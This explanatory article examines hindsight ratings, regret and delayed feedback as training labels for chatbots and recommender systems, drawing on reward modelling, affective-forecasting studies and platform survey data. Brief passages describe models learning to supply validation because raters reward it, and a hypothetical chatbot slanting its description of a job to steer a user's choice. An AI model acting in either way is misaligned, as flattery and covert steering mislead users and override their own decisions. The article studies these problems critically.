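# Hindsight judgments, regret and delayed feedback as training labels for what people would want on reflection

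## What is a hindsight label, and what is it meant to measure?

A hindsight label is a person's judgment of advice, a recommendation or a choice, made after learning about or living through some of its consequences. The judgment may be a rating, a choice between two answers or an expression of regret, and developers can use it to train an AI system. Most of the human feedback that shapes today's chatbots instead records immediate approval, because people rate an answer during the conversation or just after it, before anyone knows what will come of it.

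Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to accept a job offer from another company. The chatbot gives reasons for accepting and recommends that she do so. She finds the answer clear and encouraging, rates it five out of five, and takes the job. After a week, the chatbot's developer asks her to rate the advice again. She gives it two, because she knows nobody in the new office and the commute is longer than she expected. After a year she gives it four. The developer now has three different ratings of the same answer. Training a system on the first would lead it to give more advice of this kind, while training it on the second would lead it to give less.

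### How a rating becomes a training label

A chatbot starts out as a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It can continue a question in many ways, and predicting text does not by itself favour the continuation a user would find helpful. Developers add that preference through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the usual form, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Each pick is a training label, a recorded judgment that the system learns to predict or to score well on.

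People cannot rate every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them. It assigns each answer a number, r, and the standard assumption is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded picks as well as possible. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this procedure in *RLHS*. They also used direct preference optimization, a shortcut that adjusts the chatbot on the recorded picks without a separate reward model.

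A developer could replace the immediate ratings with the year-later ones and train a different chatbot with much the same equations, which do not depend on when people give their judgments. Even a reward model that fits the immediate ratings perfectly has learned only what people approve of at the time. Using the later ratings does create a practical problem, because the woman acted on only one answer and so can rate it but cannot really compare it with another. The developer has to build comparisons from different people's ratings or train the reward model to predict the star ratings directly.

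Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) grant in *Position* that immediate ratings work well where a user can judge success on the spot, such as whether an answer follows instructions or code runs. They are concerned about personal advice, for instance about a relationship or a difficult choice, where the answer people most welcome is often not the one that helps them most in the long run. Raters tend to reward validation and agreement in these cases, so the model learns to supply both. The authors argue that providers should offer at least one opt-in mode that measures delayed outcomes such as clarity, regret and progress toward the user's goals, but they don't test such a mode.

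### What developers say they are aiming at

In writing, at least two leading developers reject immediate approval as the goal. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. They want Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to immediate interests, and they define acceptable reliance on Claude as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". In their example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if that person has said they want to get better at programming. Askell and colleagues also warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

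OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. It explains in the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that more capable models have to understand human intentions and values as well as the instructions they receive. In a passage of the Spec that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and asks its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, a model may point out that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its forecast of what the user will eventually think as "a decision the user has already made".

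That restriction affects how hindsight labels may be used. Suppose a chatbot trained to predict people's verdicts a year later predicts that this woman will regret taking the job. It could tell her that people in her position often underestimate the commute. It could also slant its description of the job so that she turns it down. The labels and the accuracy of the prediction would be the same in both cases, but OpenAI's wording permits only the first.

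Neither passage comes with a method for finding out what a user would endorse on reflection. Hindsight labels are one candidate for the job.

### Reflective preference

A reflective preference is what a person would want if she were well informed and had time to think. Philosophers have long studied a similar idea in full-information accounts of a person's good. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, roughly summarizes them as the view that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she fully grasped her situation and the ways her life might go, with her imagination as well as her intellect. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, identifies John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges as a precursor. Under this test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option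 does more for her well-being.

The reason for bringing in information is that people can want things that would be bad for them and fail to want things that would be good for them. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. He also imagines that he himself would love pineapple if he tried it, though he has no desire to try it.

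In Peter Railton's version, the fully informed person considers what she would want her actual, less informed self to want, which can differ from what she wants for herself. A woman who already knew everything about the new office would have no use for a trial day there, but she would tell her less informed self to ask for one. Similarly, after a year in the job she might not want to do it again, having learned what she could from it, and still be glad that she went. The survey questions "Would you choose this now?" and "Was it right for you to choose it then?" can therefore get different answers, and the second is closer to Railton's question.

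These accounts have serious critics, including Sobel (1994), who called the whole approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. One difficulty is that to compare two lives fairly, the informed self must know what it is like to live each of them, and knowing one may prevent her from knowing the other. For example, a woman who joins a monastery after twenty years in finance can't find out what it is like to be a nun who never left the village.

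According to Beaulieu in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati objects that the verdicts of our fully informed selves have no authority over us, because the account identifies a person with her current motives, and she may hold ideals about whom to become that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that such ideals can count as part of the person's motives. This may rescue the theory, but it is less help to a developer, who would have to find out which ideals a user holds and would also face the question of whether a later self has any authority over an earlier one.

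David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should bother to inform them first. He compares this to charging a watch, which makes sense only because there is a correct time independent of the watch's reading. Sobel replies that cleansing the palate between ice cream flavours makes sense even if a taster's favourite depends only on her own taste, because it lets her respond to what each flavour is really like. Training doesn't require settling this dispute. Whether informed preferences constitute a person's good or merely track it, a hindsight label is meant to match something other than itself, and it can be wrong.

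A person's reflective preference may also differ from what would be best for her happiness, or even her well-being. Even if she were fully informed, the woman might take the duller of two jobs to live near a sick parent. Full-information theorists have usually allowed for such self-sacrifice by saying that only some of a person's informed desires concern her own good.

Reflective preferences are the answers people would give in a condition that nobody is ever in, so no dataset can contain them. A dataset holds the answers people actually gave, with whatever information, patience and mood they had that day, and collecting more of these answers does not change that. Sobel mentions the common complaint that one could not know much about what a highly idealized agent would want.

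### Three ways of giving the rater hindsight

The most literal kind of hindsight label is a person's later judgment of consequences they have lived through, like the woman's ratings after a week and after a year. It draws on real experience, but it is slow to collect, and the developer has to find the person again.

A developer can instead disclose information and ask for a new rating. The day after the conversation, the woman learns that a third of the new company's staff left last year, and she rates the advice again before signing anything. This takes minutes, and the information can cover her old job as well as the new one. But knowing how many people left doesn't give her the experience of working there.

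The third kind uses simulated hindsight. A model generates plausible consequences, and an evaluator sees them before giving a rating. Liang and colleagues propose this for training because exposing real people to real consequences is costly and ethically difficult. The evaluator need not be the user or even a person, and in their main training runs it was another language model. The rating therefore depends on how well the simulator predicts events and how well the evaluator stands in for the user.

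All three count as hindsight labels, but evidence for one does not necessarily apply to the others. For example, people who change their ratings after reading a simulated outcome might not change them in the same direction after a year at work.

### Regret, returns and the other "regret"

A hindsight label could ask about felt regret, the painful judgment that one would have done better to choose otherwise. Regret is narrower than disappointment. The woman may dislike her new job without regretting that she took it, if she believes her old department was about to close. Regret is also about the choice rather than the advice. She could be delighted with the job and still think the chatbot served her badly because it never mentioned the commute.

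When people haven't said whether they regret a choice, developers often infer it from behaviour, such as returning a purchase, cancelling a subscription or quitting a job. Records of these actions are cheap to collect and cover people who would never fill in a survey. But people can act this way without regret, or have regrets and not act on them. They may return shoes they like because the size is wrong, or keep bad ones because the post office is far away. Similarly, an employee may stay because they need the salary, not because they are content.

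In machine learning, "regret" usually names a quantity with no feeling in it, the reward that a system loses relative to the best policy in some comparison set. If the best policy earns μ* per round on average, and the system's choice in round t earns μₜ on average, then after T rounds

Regret(T) = T·μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T).

Suppose a news app keeps recommending articles that 10% of readers finish, when it could have recommended articles that 12% finish. After 1,000 recommendations its regret is 20 finished articles, even if no reader feels sorry about anything. An app that maximises clicks perfectly has zero regret measured in clicks, even if all its users wish they had gone to bed instead of reading. Both senses of regret can appear in the same literature. For example, Liang and colleagues report a "regret rate" from their study with human participants, which measures felt regret, or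 how often users regretted their decisions.

### When the label would equal the preference

A hindsight label would match the person's reflective preference if all of the following held.

1. She knows the consequences that matter. After a year the woman knows her boss and her pay, but not whether the company will survive or what the hours will do to her health.
2. She can compare those consequences with what would have happened had she chosen otherwise.
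3. She remembers accurately, both how the year went and what the chatbot told her.
4. She judges by standards that have authority over the choice. Standards that the job itself has instilled in her may not qualify, and neither may a verdict that rests on plain luck.
5. She actually answers the question, and answers it honestly.

No real label meets all five conditions, but it only has to come closer than the five stars she gave on the spot. It also matters a good deal whether the errors lean in one direction. If some people remember the year as slightly better than it was and others as slightly worse, a reward model with enough data can still learn which advice is better. But if the people who hated their new jobs have stopped using the chatbot and never see the survey, the reward model will learn that the advice was good, and more data of the same kind will make its estimate more precise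 without correcting the error.

The comparison in the second condition is probably the hardest to supply, because a person normally lives through only one option. If u(new) is how well the year in the new job goes, by the standards she would hold on reflection, and u(old) is how well the same year would have gone had she stayed, then her reflective preference depends on whether u(new) − u(old) is positive. She learns about u(new) from experience, but for u(old) she has to rely on memories of the place, some gossip from former colleagues and her imagination. Her four-star rating is consistent with either a better year in the old job or a far worse one. Asking about regret prompts her to compare the two, but she still has to guess u(old).

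Other people's verdicts help somewhat. The developer could look at users who had similar offers and stayed where they were, although those users probably liked their old jobs more to begin with. It could also randomly vary its advice to users for whom the choice was close, and compare their verdicts a year later. That would estimate the advice's average effect, which may differ from its effect on her, and many people would object to a company randomising career advice. The difficulty disappears in an artificial setting where the developer has full information about every option, which nobody has for jobs. Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop in which they knew the price and features of every product, so they could score each purchase against the cheapest product that would have met the customer's need.

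A person choosing between restaurants, films or news articles can try both options and come fairly close to being one of Mill's competent judges, but she mostly cannot do this with a job, a marriage or an operation. Immediate approval is the least adequate guide to those decisions.

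## Why might people judge better afterwards than beforehand?

The main psychological argument for asking people again later is that they often mispredict how the outcomes of their choices will make them feel. Psychologists call these predictions affective forecasts. The woman with the job offer made one when she gave five stars to the chatbot's advice to take the job, since she probably wouldn't have rated it so highly if she had expected to hate the work. A year later, she can judge the advice by how the job actually makes her feel.

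In *Affective Forecasting* (2003), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert divide a forecast into four parts: whether the feelings will be pleasant or unpleasant, which emotions they will be, how strong they will be and how long they will last. People predict the first part very accurately, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review written for donors and researchers. The woman knows that a raise will please her and that a longer commute won't. The best-known errors concern strength and duration. People tend to expect stronger and longer-lasting feelings than they end up having, which is called the impact bias.

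### Coming to terms with a loss

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports six studies of bad news, including the end of a romance, an electoral defeat and the denial of tenure. Tenure is a permanent university post, and an assistant professor who is refused it usually has to leave. The researchers asked current assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after either decision, and asked former assistant professors from the same university, whose cases had been decided, how happy they were. The current ones expected to be much less happy for the first five years if they were refused, but the former ones who had been refused were about as happy as those who had succeeded. A later meta-analysis estimated the gap between forecast and experience in this study at 0.69 standard deviations, which is moderately large.

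The forecasters were not the people who had lived through the decision, so some of the gap might reflect differences between the two groups. But Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues also tested an explanation in the laboratory, which they call immune neglect. People have ways of making bad news bearable, such as finding fault with whoever delivered it, but they overlook these when they predict how they will feel. In one experiment, students applied for a job and were turned down, either by a single interviewer or by a panel whose verdict was harder to dismiss. Students expected to feel equally bad in both cases, but those rejected by the single interviewer recovered better.

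Immune neglect can also lead people to choose the wrong thing. In *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002), photography students made two prints and gave one away. Some could swap the prints later and others could not. Students expected this to make no difference to how much they liked the print they kept, but those who could still swap liked theirs less. When other students could pick between the two arrangements, about two thirds chose the one that allowed a swap. People apparently accept a choice more readily once they can't undo it.

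The Happier Lives Institute cites a similar finding that patients with a reversible ostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, were less satisfied with their lives than patients with a permanent one. These patients weren't randomly assigned to their operations, so this is weaker evidence than the photography experiment. Still, both findings suggest that people could rate advice to keep their options open more highly when they receive it than they do later. The advice could still be good, because being able to leave a job is valuable if the job turns out to be terrible.

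### Thinking about only one thing

Immune neglect mainly explains why people overestimate the effects of bad events. Focalism, the other proposed cause, also applies to good events. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) define it as overestimating how much one will think about an event and underestimating how much one will think about other things. For example, a football fan who imagines a big win doesn't think about the deadline at work or the car that needs fixing.

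In a study by Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), college football fans predicted how happy they would be in the days after a game. They overestimated the effect of both victory and defeat, and the error was linked to overestimating how much they would think about the game. Some fans first estimated how long they would spend in class, at meals and with friends over the coming days. Their forecasts were more moderate, though still too extreme.

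Schkade and Kahneman (1998) found a similar error in judgments about where to live. People in California and in the American Midwest reported almost the same life satisfaction, about 2.8 on a scale from −5 to +5. Both groups predicted that Californians would be about 0.6 points more satisfied. Californians liked their weather better, but weather affected life satisfaction less than either group assumed.

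A conversation with a chatbot about a job offer seems likely to encourage focalism, since it is only about the job. The diary result also suggests a remedy that doesn't need hindsight. Before giving its advice, the chatbot could ask the woman to describe an ordinary Tuesday in the new job, from getting up to going to bed. That would probably remove only part of the error, but it would take a few minutes rather than a year of waiting.

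### How much of the bias comes from the question?

In a typical forecasting study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some days later. After the event, they ask how happy people feel in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people understood the two questions differently. Someone who has just been told to imagine an election result may take the first question to be about the election.

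Researchers asked 394 undergraduates with a preferred candidate to predict how happy they would be if Barack Obama won the 2008 US presidential election. Obama's supporters predicted about 7.5 on a nine-point scale and John McCain's about 3, whether the question concerned their happiness in general or their happiness about the result. One to three days after Obama's victory, students asked about their general happiness gave more moderate answers than they had predicted, as the impact bias implies. But among those asked about their happiness with the result, McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted. In a follow-up about a future election, at least three quarters of those asked the general question said they had taken it to be about the election.

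Rewording the question helped in a study of exam grades too. Most students got a lower grade than they had expected. With the usual wording, these students had predicted a general happiness of 4.42 out of nine and later reported 6.36. Another group first answered two extra questions, which separated feelings about the grade from overall mood. They predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, so the gap between prediction and report was about two thirds smaller.

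Levine and colleagues then combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. Forecasts exceeded experience by 0.55 standard deviations on average, but the result depended heavily on what people had to report and when:

| What people reported | Right after the event | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out contrary studies, misclassified others, miscoded some results and averaged in experiments designed to reduce the bias. Their corrections raised the figure for delayed reports about the event from 0.37 to 0.53. For immediate reports about the event, they got 0.50, or 0.35 without the disputed studies.

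Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, defended their coding and pointed out that even with the corrections, the bias was still largest for delayed reports of general feelings. They also ran a new experiment on what counts as a delay. Forecasters read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who read the article and answered immediately averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. People who watched a neutral two-minute video between reading and answering averaged 2.93.

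The size of the bias in predicting feelings about an event therefore remains in dispute, and only seven studies in the meta-analysis measured those feelings after a delay. Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood. Later evidence is consistent with this. Lench and Levine found in preliminary work, according to a grant summary on Grantome, that people overestimate how often and how long they will feel an emotion but are far more accurate about its intensity. Doré and colleagues (2016) followed Americans for ten years after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and found that they predicted their future feelings about the attacks fairly well.

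The wording of the later survey therefore matters a great deal for hindsight labels. Asking "How do you feel about having taken the job?" brings the job back to mind, and people may already be fairly good at forecasting their answer. Their forecasts fail most clearly for "How are you these days?", but that answer also depends on the woman's health, her marriage and the weather. A developer would need many such answers, and a comparison group, to learn anything about the advice.

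### When does a wrong forecast lead to a wrong choice?

If the woman has two job offers and overestimates by a factor of two how happy each would make her, she will still pick the better one. Multiplying every forecast by the same factor leaves the order of the options unchanged, and an immediate preference between two answers records only the order. Levine and colleagues argue in their reply that people often choose by how intense the best and worst moments will be, so an accurate forecast of intensity can help them choose well even if they get the duration wrong.

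The order of the options can change when the error is larger for some considerations than for others. If the woman expects the new job to add six points to her happiness when it will add only three, and correctly expects the commute to subtract four, she will take a job that leaves her a point worse off. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of car buyers, who may overestimate how much pleasure a new car will bring and be better off spending the money on something else.

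Comparing options can lead people to give too much weight to the features that differ most. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) studied undergraduates who were about to be randomly assigned to dormitories for three years. When predicting their happiness, the students gave more weight to the buildings, which differed a lot, than to social life, which differed less, though they said, when asked directly, that social life mattered more. Similarly, a person comparing job offers may focus on salary because it is easy to compare.

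How long feelings last can also change which of two options turns out worse. The Happier Lives Institute describes a tendency for intense feelings to fade faster than mild ones, possibly because people put more effort into dealing with a serious blow. Someone might turn down a job to avoid a humiliating month of training and accept another with a small daily irritation that never goes away.

It is hard to say how often any of this happens. Levine and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which predicted and experienced feelings had an average correlation of 0.28. That is low, but it measures whether the people who predict the strongest reactions go on to have them. Choosing well depends on knowing which of two options would suit you better, and a study that follows each person through only one outcome can't test that. Levine and colleagues' election study found a much higher correlation,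 0.89 for feelings about the result, probably in large part because the sample mixed Obama's supporters with McCain's.

### Does hindsight do any better?

The later judgment can be poor even if the forecast was very bad. Both may contain the same error, or the later judgment may contain new ones. When the woman looks back, she may misremember the year, or she may have come to accept a job she should have left.

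She still has to guess how the year would have gone in her old job, and living through the new one doesn't remove focalism from that guess. Riis and colleagues (2005) found this kind of error among patients on hemodialysis, a treatment that filters the blood when the kidneys fail. On a scale from −2 to +2, the patients reported an average mood of 0.7 and healthy people 0.8. Healthy people thought their mood would be −0.4 if they were patients. The patients knew what dialysis was like, but they too overestimated the difference, guessing that their mood would be 1.2 if they were healthy.

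In the same way, a woman who dislikes her new commute may imagine a happier year in the old office than she would have had. A label based on her regret would then be wrong, even though the regret was sincere. People are also poor at forecasting regret. Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) found that subway riders overestimated how much more they would regret narrowly missing a train than missing it by a wide margin. So a chatbot that steers users away from whatever they fear regretting may protect them from regret they would barely have felt.

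The stronger argument for hindsight may be that people learn facts. In Levine and colleagues' exam study, 60% of students expected a grade in the A range and 18% got one. When asked specifically about their grades, the students were on average quite good at predicting how a disappointing one would make them feel, but much worse at predicting that they would get it. Similarly, the woman's rating fell after a week partly because the commute took longer than she had expected, and she could have made that mistake even if she knew how a long commute would make her feel. Hindsight would still have this benefit even if Levine and colleagues are right about the impact bias. It is also the benefit that disclosure or a good simulation could provide before anyone takes the job.

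### Learning from somebody else's experience

People judge a job too late to change their own decision to take it, but their judgment can help the next person with a similar offer. Most hindsight labels would be used this way, which works only if one person's experience helps predict another's.

In the first experiment of *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009), women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and their forecasts were about half as far off. This experiment had only 25 forecasts, but a second one, in which 88 students predicted their reactions to a peer's evaluation, had a similar result. Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015) argue in *Predicting What We Will Like* that asking a stranger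 can be as good as asking a friend.

Some simple arithmetic explains how a stranger can win. Suppose people's reactions to the same event vary around an average with standard deviation σ, and everyone reports their own reaction accurately. If a woman predicts her reaction from the average report of n randomly chosen people like her, her expected squared error is

σ²(1 + 1/n).

With σ equal to one point, the squared error is 2 with one report, 1.1 with ten, and never less than 1, because she can't learn from other people's reports how she differs from the average. If her imagination always overshoots by 1.5 points, its squared error is 2.25, so she would do better to ask one stranger. If it always overshoots by only half a point, its squared error is 0.25, and she should rely on it however many strangers she could ask.

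Other people's reports are therefore most useful when people react similarly to an experience but are bad at imagining it beforehand. A reward model trained on hindsight labels could reduce σ by learning from people who resemble the user, for instance in age, occupation and what they hope to get from the job. It could not correct an error that the reports share, such as remembering the old job too fondly.

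The participants in the 2009 experiments thought that information about the man or the evaluation would help them more than a stranger's reaction, and independent judges agreed. This is a problem for a developer who relies on immediate approval, because an answer that describes the new office in detail may well get a higher rating than one reporting that most people in similar jobs were disappointed, even if the second is the better guide.

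Advisers who have not lived through something can also misjudge what matters to those who have. In a study by Schroeder and Epley (2020), cited by the Happier Lives Institute, charity donors guessed how homeless people would rate their own needs on a ten-point scale. The donors guessed 8.84 for physical needs such as food and 6.81 for psychological needs such as meaning and purpose, but homeless people rated both at about 8.5. A paid rater judging career advice for a stranger is in much the same position as those donors, so asking people who took the jobs would help.

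Speed dates differ greatly from careers, however. Each woman and the stranger whose rating she had seen met the same man for five minutes and judged only how much they enjoyed it. Two people in the same job can have different bosses and want different things from it. If the woman is weighing the job offer against living near a sick parent, she can't decide just from other people's reports that they enjoyed the work, even if there are many and all are accurate.

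## What have recommender systems learned from surveys and measured regret?

Social media and video companies use recommender systems to choose which post or video a person sees next. These systems learn mainly from behaviour such as clicks and watch time, but many also learn from short surveys, using a few people's answers to predict how everyone else will react. People usually answer within seconds of seeing a video, so their answers reflect much less hindsight than someone's rating of career advice after a year in the job. Researchers have also asked small groups of people which of their social media sessions they regretted.

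### How a survey answer enters the ranking

As Cunningham explains in *Ranking by Engagement*, platforms mostly show users the items they are most likely to click, reply to or share. A model estimates the probability of each action for each candidate item, and a formula, often a weighted sum, combines the estimates into one score. The highest-scoring items go to the top of the feed.

Actions are ambiguous, however. Someone may watch a street fight to the end and wish they hadn't. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 post in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they later say they dislike them. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes clicks, likes and watch time as partial and often conflicting stand-ins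 for satisfaction, which nobody can observe.

With a survey, a company can ask a random sample of users about a video, train a model to predict their answers, and apply the model to everybody. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that guessing someone's survey answer isn't really different from guessing whether they will click. The simplest way to use the guess is to add a term to the score:

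score = P(finish) + 4 × P(like) + w × P(satisfied)

The company chooses the weight w. Suppose the models make these predictions for one user:

| Video | P(finish) | P(like) | P(satisfied) | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street fight | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Bicycle repair | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.09 |

Without the survey term the fight comes first. The videos change places once w exceeds 0.4.

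Real predictions usually differ less than this. Cunningham and colleagues summarized a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. At this correlation, if half of all answers are favourable and the predictions are well calibrated, the predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.1, so most of them fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The two videos might then get 0.45 and 0.55, and the company would need a weight above 1.6 to reverse their order.

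### Two platforms that rank by survey answers

In January 2026, Meta described how it uses a survey to rank Reels, Facebook's short videos. Every day it picks some viewing sessions at random and asks people to rate the video they have just watched on a scale from 1 to 5: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Meta's engineers reduced the answers to two categories, weighted them to correct for differences between people who respond and people who don't, and trained a small model to predict them. This model takes the main ranking model's existing predictions as inputs, which helps it generalize from very few surveys. Meta uses its output to find candidate videos and later as part of the final score.

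Of the videos that Meta's older rules for guessing interests picked as good matches, 48.3% were good matches by the users' own answers. The new model raised this precision to 63.2% and found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better user retention.

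The Chinese video company Kuaishou asks even sooner. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, put the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen while the video is still playing. It appears once the person has watched seven seconds or half of the video, and they can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of people click on it, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

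With so few answers, ordinary training would let the behavioural data drown them out. Li and colleagues therefore gave the survey its own part of the model, consisting of a small add-on to the lower layers and a separate network that predicts satisfaction. Behaviour can't alter these parts, and errors in predicting satisfaction can't alter the main model directly. The whole system learns by reducing a combined loss:

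L = L(behaviour) + λ₁ L(survey) + λ₂ L(preference)

The behaviour loss falls when the main model ranks videos in the order that people's actions imply. The survey loss falls when the separate network ranks videos that satisfied people above videos that didn't. The preference loss carries the survey information into the main model. It adapts direct preference optimization, which developers also use to train chatbots directly on people's choices, and it falls when the main model favours a satisfying video over an unsatisfying one by a wider margin than the survey network does. The λs set the weight of each loss. Training runs continuously, so new survey answers affect the ranking without a separate round of training.

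In a one-week test in two parts of the app, watch time rose by about 0.5%. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one part and 0.5% in the other, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Both companies measured satisfaction with the same question they had trained on. The results show that a ranking model can learn to get better survey answers from users, but not that users would give the same answers the next morning.

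### Asking people whether they will come back

In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta tried a question designed to predict retention. Immediately after a video, they asked some users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They asked other users either the question about interests or "Was this video worth your time?" They collected roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question across 18 countries.

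They then trained a model to predict whether each person would return to watch videos the next day, using past behaviour with or without the survey answer. The table gives the model's accuracy and its AUC, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen person who returned above a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Survey answer added | Accuracy | AUC | AUC for users with little history |
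|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Bakhshi and colleagues used predicted answers to it cautiously in the ranking. They raised a video's score if the probability of a favourable answer was above 0.76, lowered it if the probability was below 0.38, and otherwise left it unchanged. Under this rule, the bicycle repair video, at 0.70, would get no boost, and the fight, at 0.30, would lose at most 0.08 points and stay ahead. In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show longer-term value to users.

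The question about returning has people predict their own behaviour, so someone who wants to stop watching but can't may truthfully answer "very likely". Answers to "Was this video worth your time?" are closer to what people endorse, but they didn't help predict who would return.

It could still help retention. The question about interests also didn't improve the next-day predictions, yet Meta says that ranking by it increased retention. Weeks of better-chosen videos could bring more people back even if one answer about one video does little to predict whether someone opens the app tomorrow.

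### How much hindsight do these answers contain?

Someone who has just watched a video can tell, as she couldn't when she clicked, whether it delivered what the title promised, so her judgment at that point is enough to catch clickbait. But she doesn't yet know that she will keep watching and be tired at work. She may find each of sixty half-minute videos worth watching and still think that watching them all was not worth the half hour.

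Bakhshi and colleagues consider asking quickly an advantage because people have less to remember, and Li and colleagues want to measure the immediate experience. That is reasonable if the aim is to choose the next video, but their labels still record immediate approval, even if people express it more deliberately than with a click.

A few platforms wait until a person's next session to ask about the last one, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes "We Met", a feature of the dating app Hinge that asks users about the quality of their offline dates. Their answers are real hindsight labels, since the users have already acted on the app's suggestion.

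The wording of a survey question can matter as much as the delay before asking it. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that "worth your time" is a low bar and that it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube has addressed this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". Platforms also get different results when they ask whether a person likes a post than when they ask whether it is good for the world, so a company that says it ranks by what users want has chosen one meaning of "want".

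### What do people regret?

In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2025), Guo, Fu and colleagues followed 17 Android users for a week. In a sample of phone sessions, a study app asked participants why they had opened each app, then took a screenshot every five seconds. From 8 p.m. each day, participants looked through the screenshots and rated the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session" from 1 to 7. The researchers waited until the evening partly because they thought people need time to compare what they did with what they could have done. A language model, GPT-4o, sorted 34,313 screenshots from Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit by activity, and agreed with human coders about 79% of the time.

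Participants most regretted sessions spent mainly on recommended posts or on comments, followed by posts from accounts they followed. They least regretted searching and private messaging. Across all phone use, they most regretted opening an app with no specific goal, followed by opening one to browse social media, and least regretted opening one to get something done. One participant said she was less likely to regret using Facebook as a planned break than using it to put off a task.

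Earlier studies had found a similar difference between active and passive use. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lukoff and colleagues sampled 86,402 sessions of app use and found that passive social media browsing felt the least meaningful. Cho and colleagues found that people rarely regretted messaging and posting but often regretted scrolling through feeds and recommendations.

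This doesn't prove that recommendations cause the regret. People may turn to them when they are bored or avoiding work, and regret the avoidance. Guo and colleagues found that the share of a session spent on recommended posts still predicted regret after they accounted for the app, session length and stated purpose. But with 17 volunteers and no random assignment, other explanations remain. A more convincing study would switch off recommendations for some users at random and ask all of them about regret in the evening.

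Ahmed and colleagues studied 21 people, mostly undergraduates, over 1,445 social media sessions. Participants wore a smartwatch and got a short survey as soon as they closed an app. Their average regret was 3.46 out of 7, and about 80% of the variation was between the same person's sessions rather than between people. YouTube and TikTok had the highest averages, at 3.80 and 3.61, and LinkedIn the lowest, at 1.70. Regret was about 0.3 points higher at night, after accounting for session length. Participants also seemed to regret sessions more after using a work app, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

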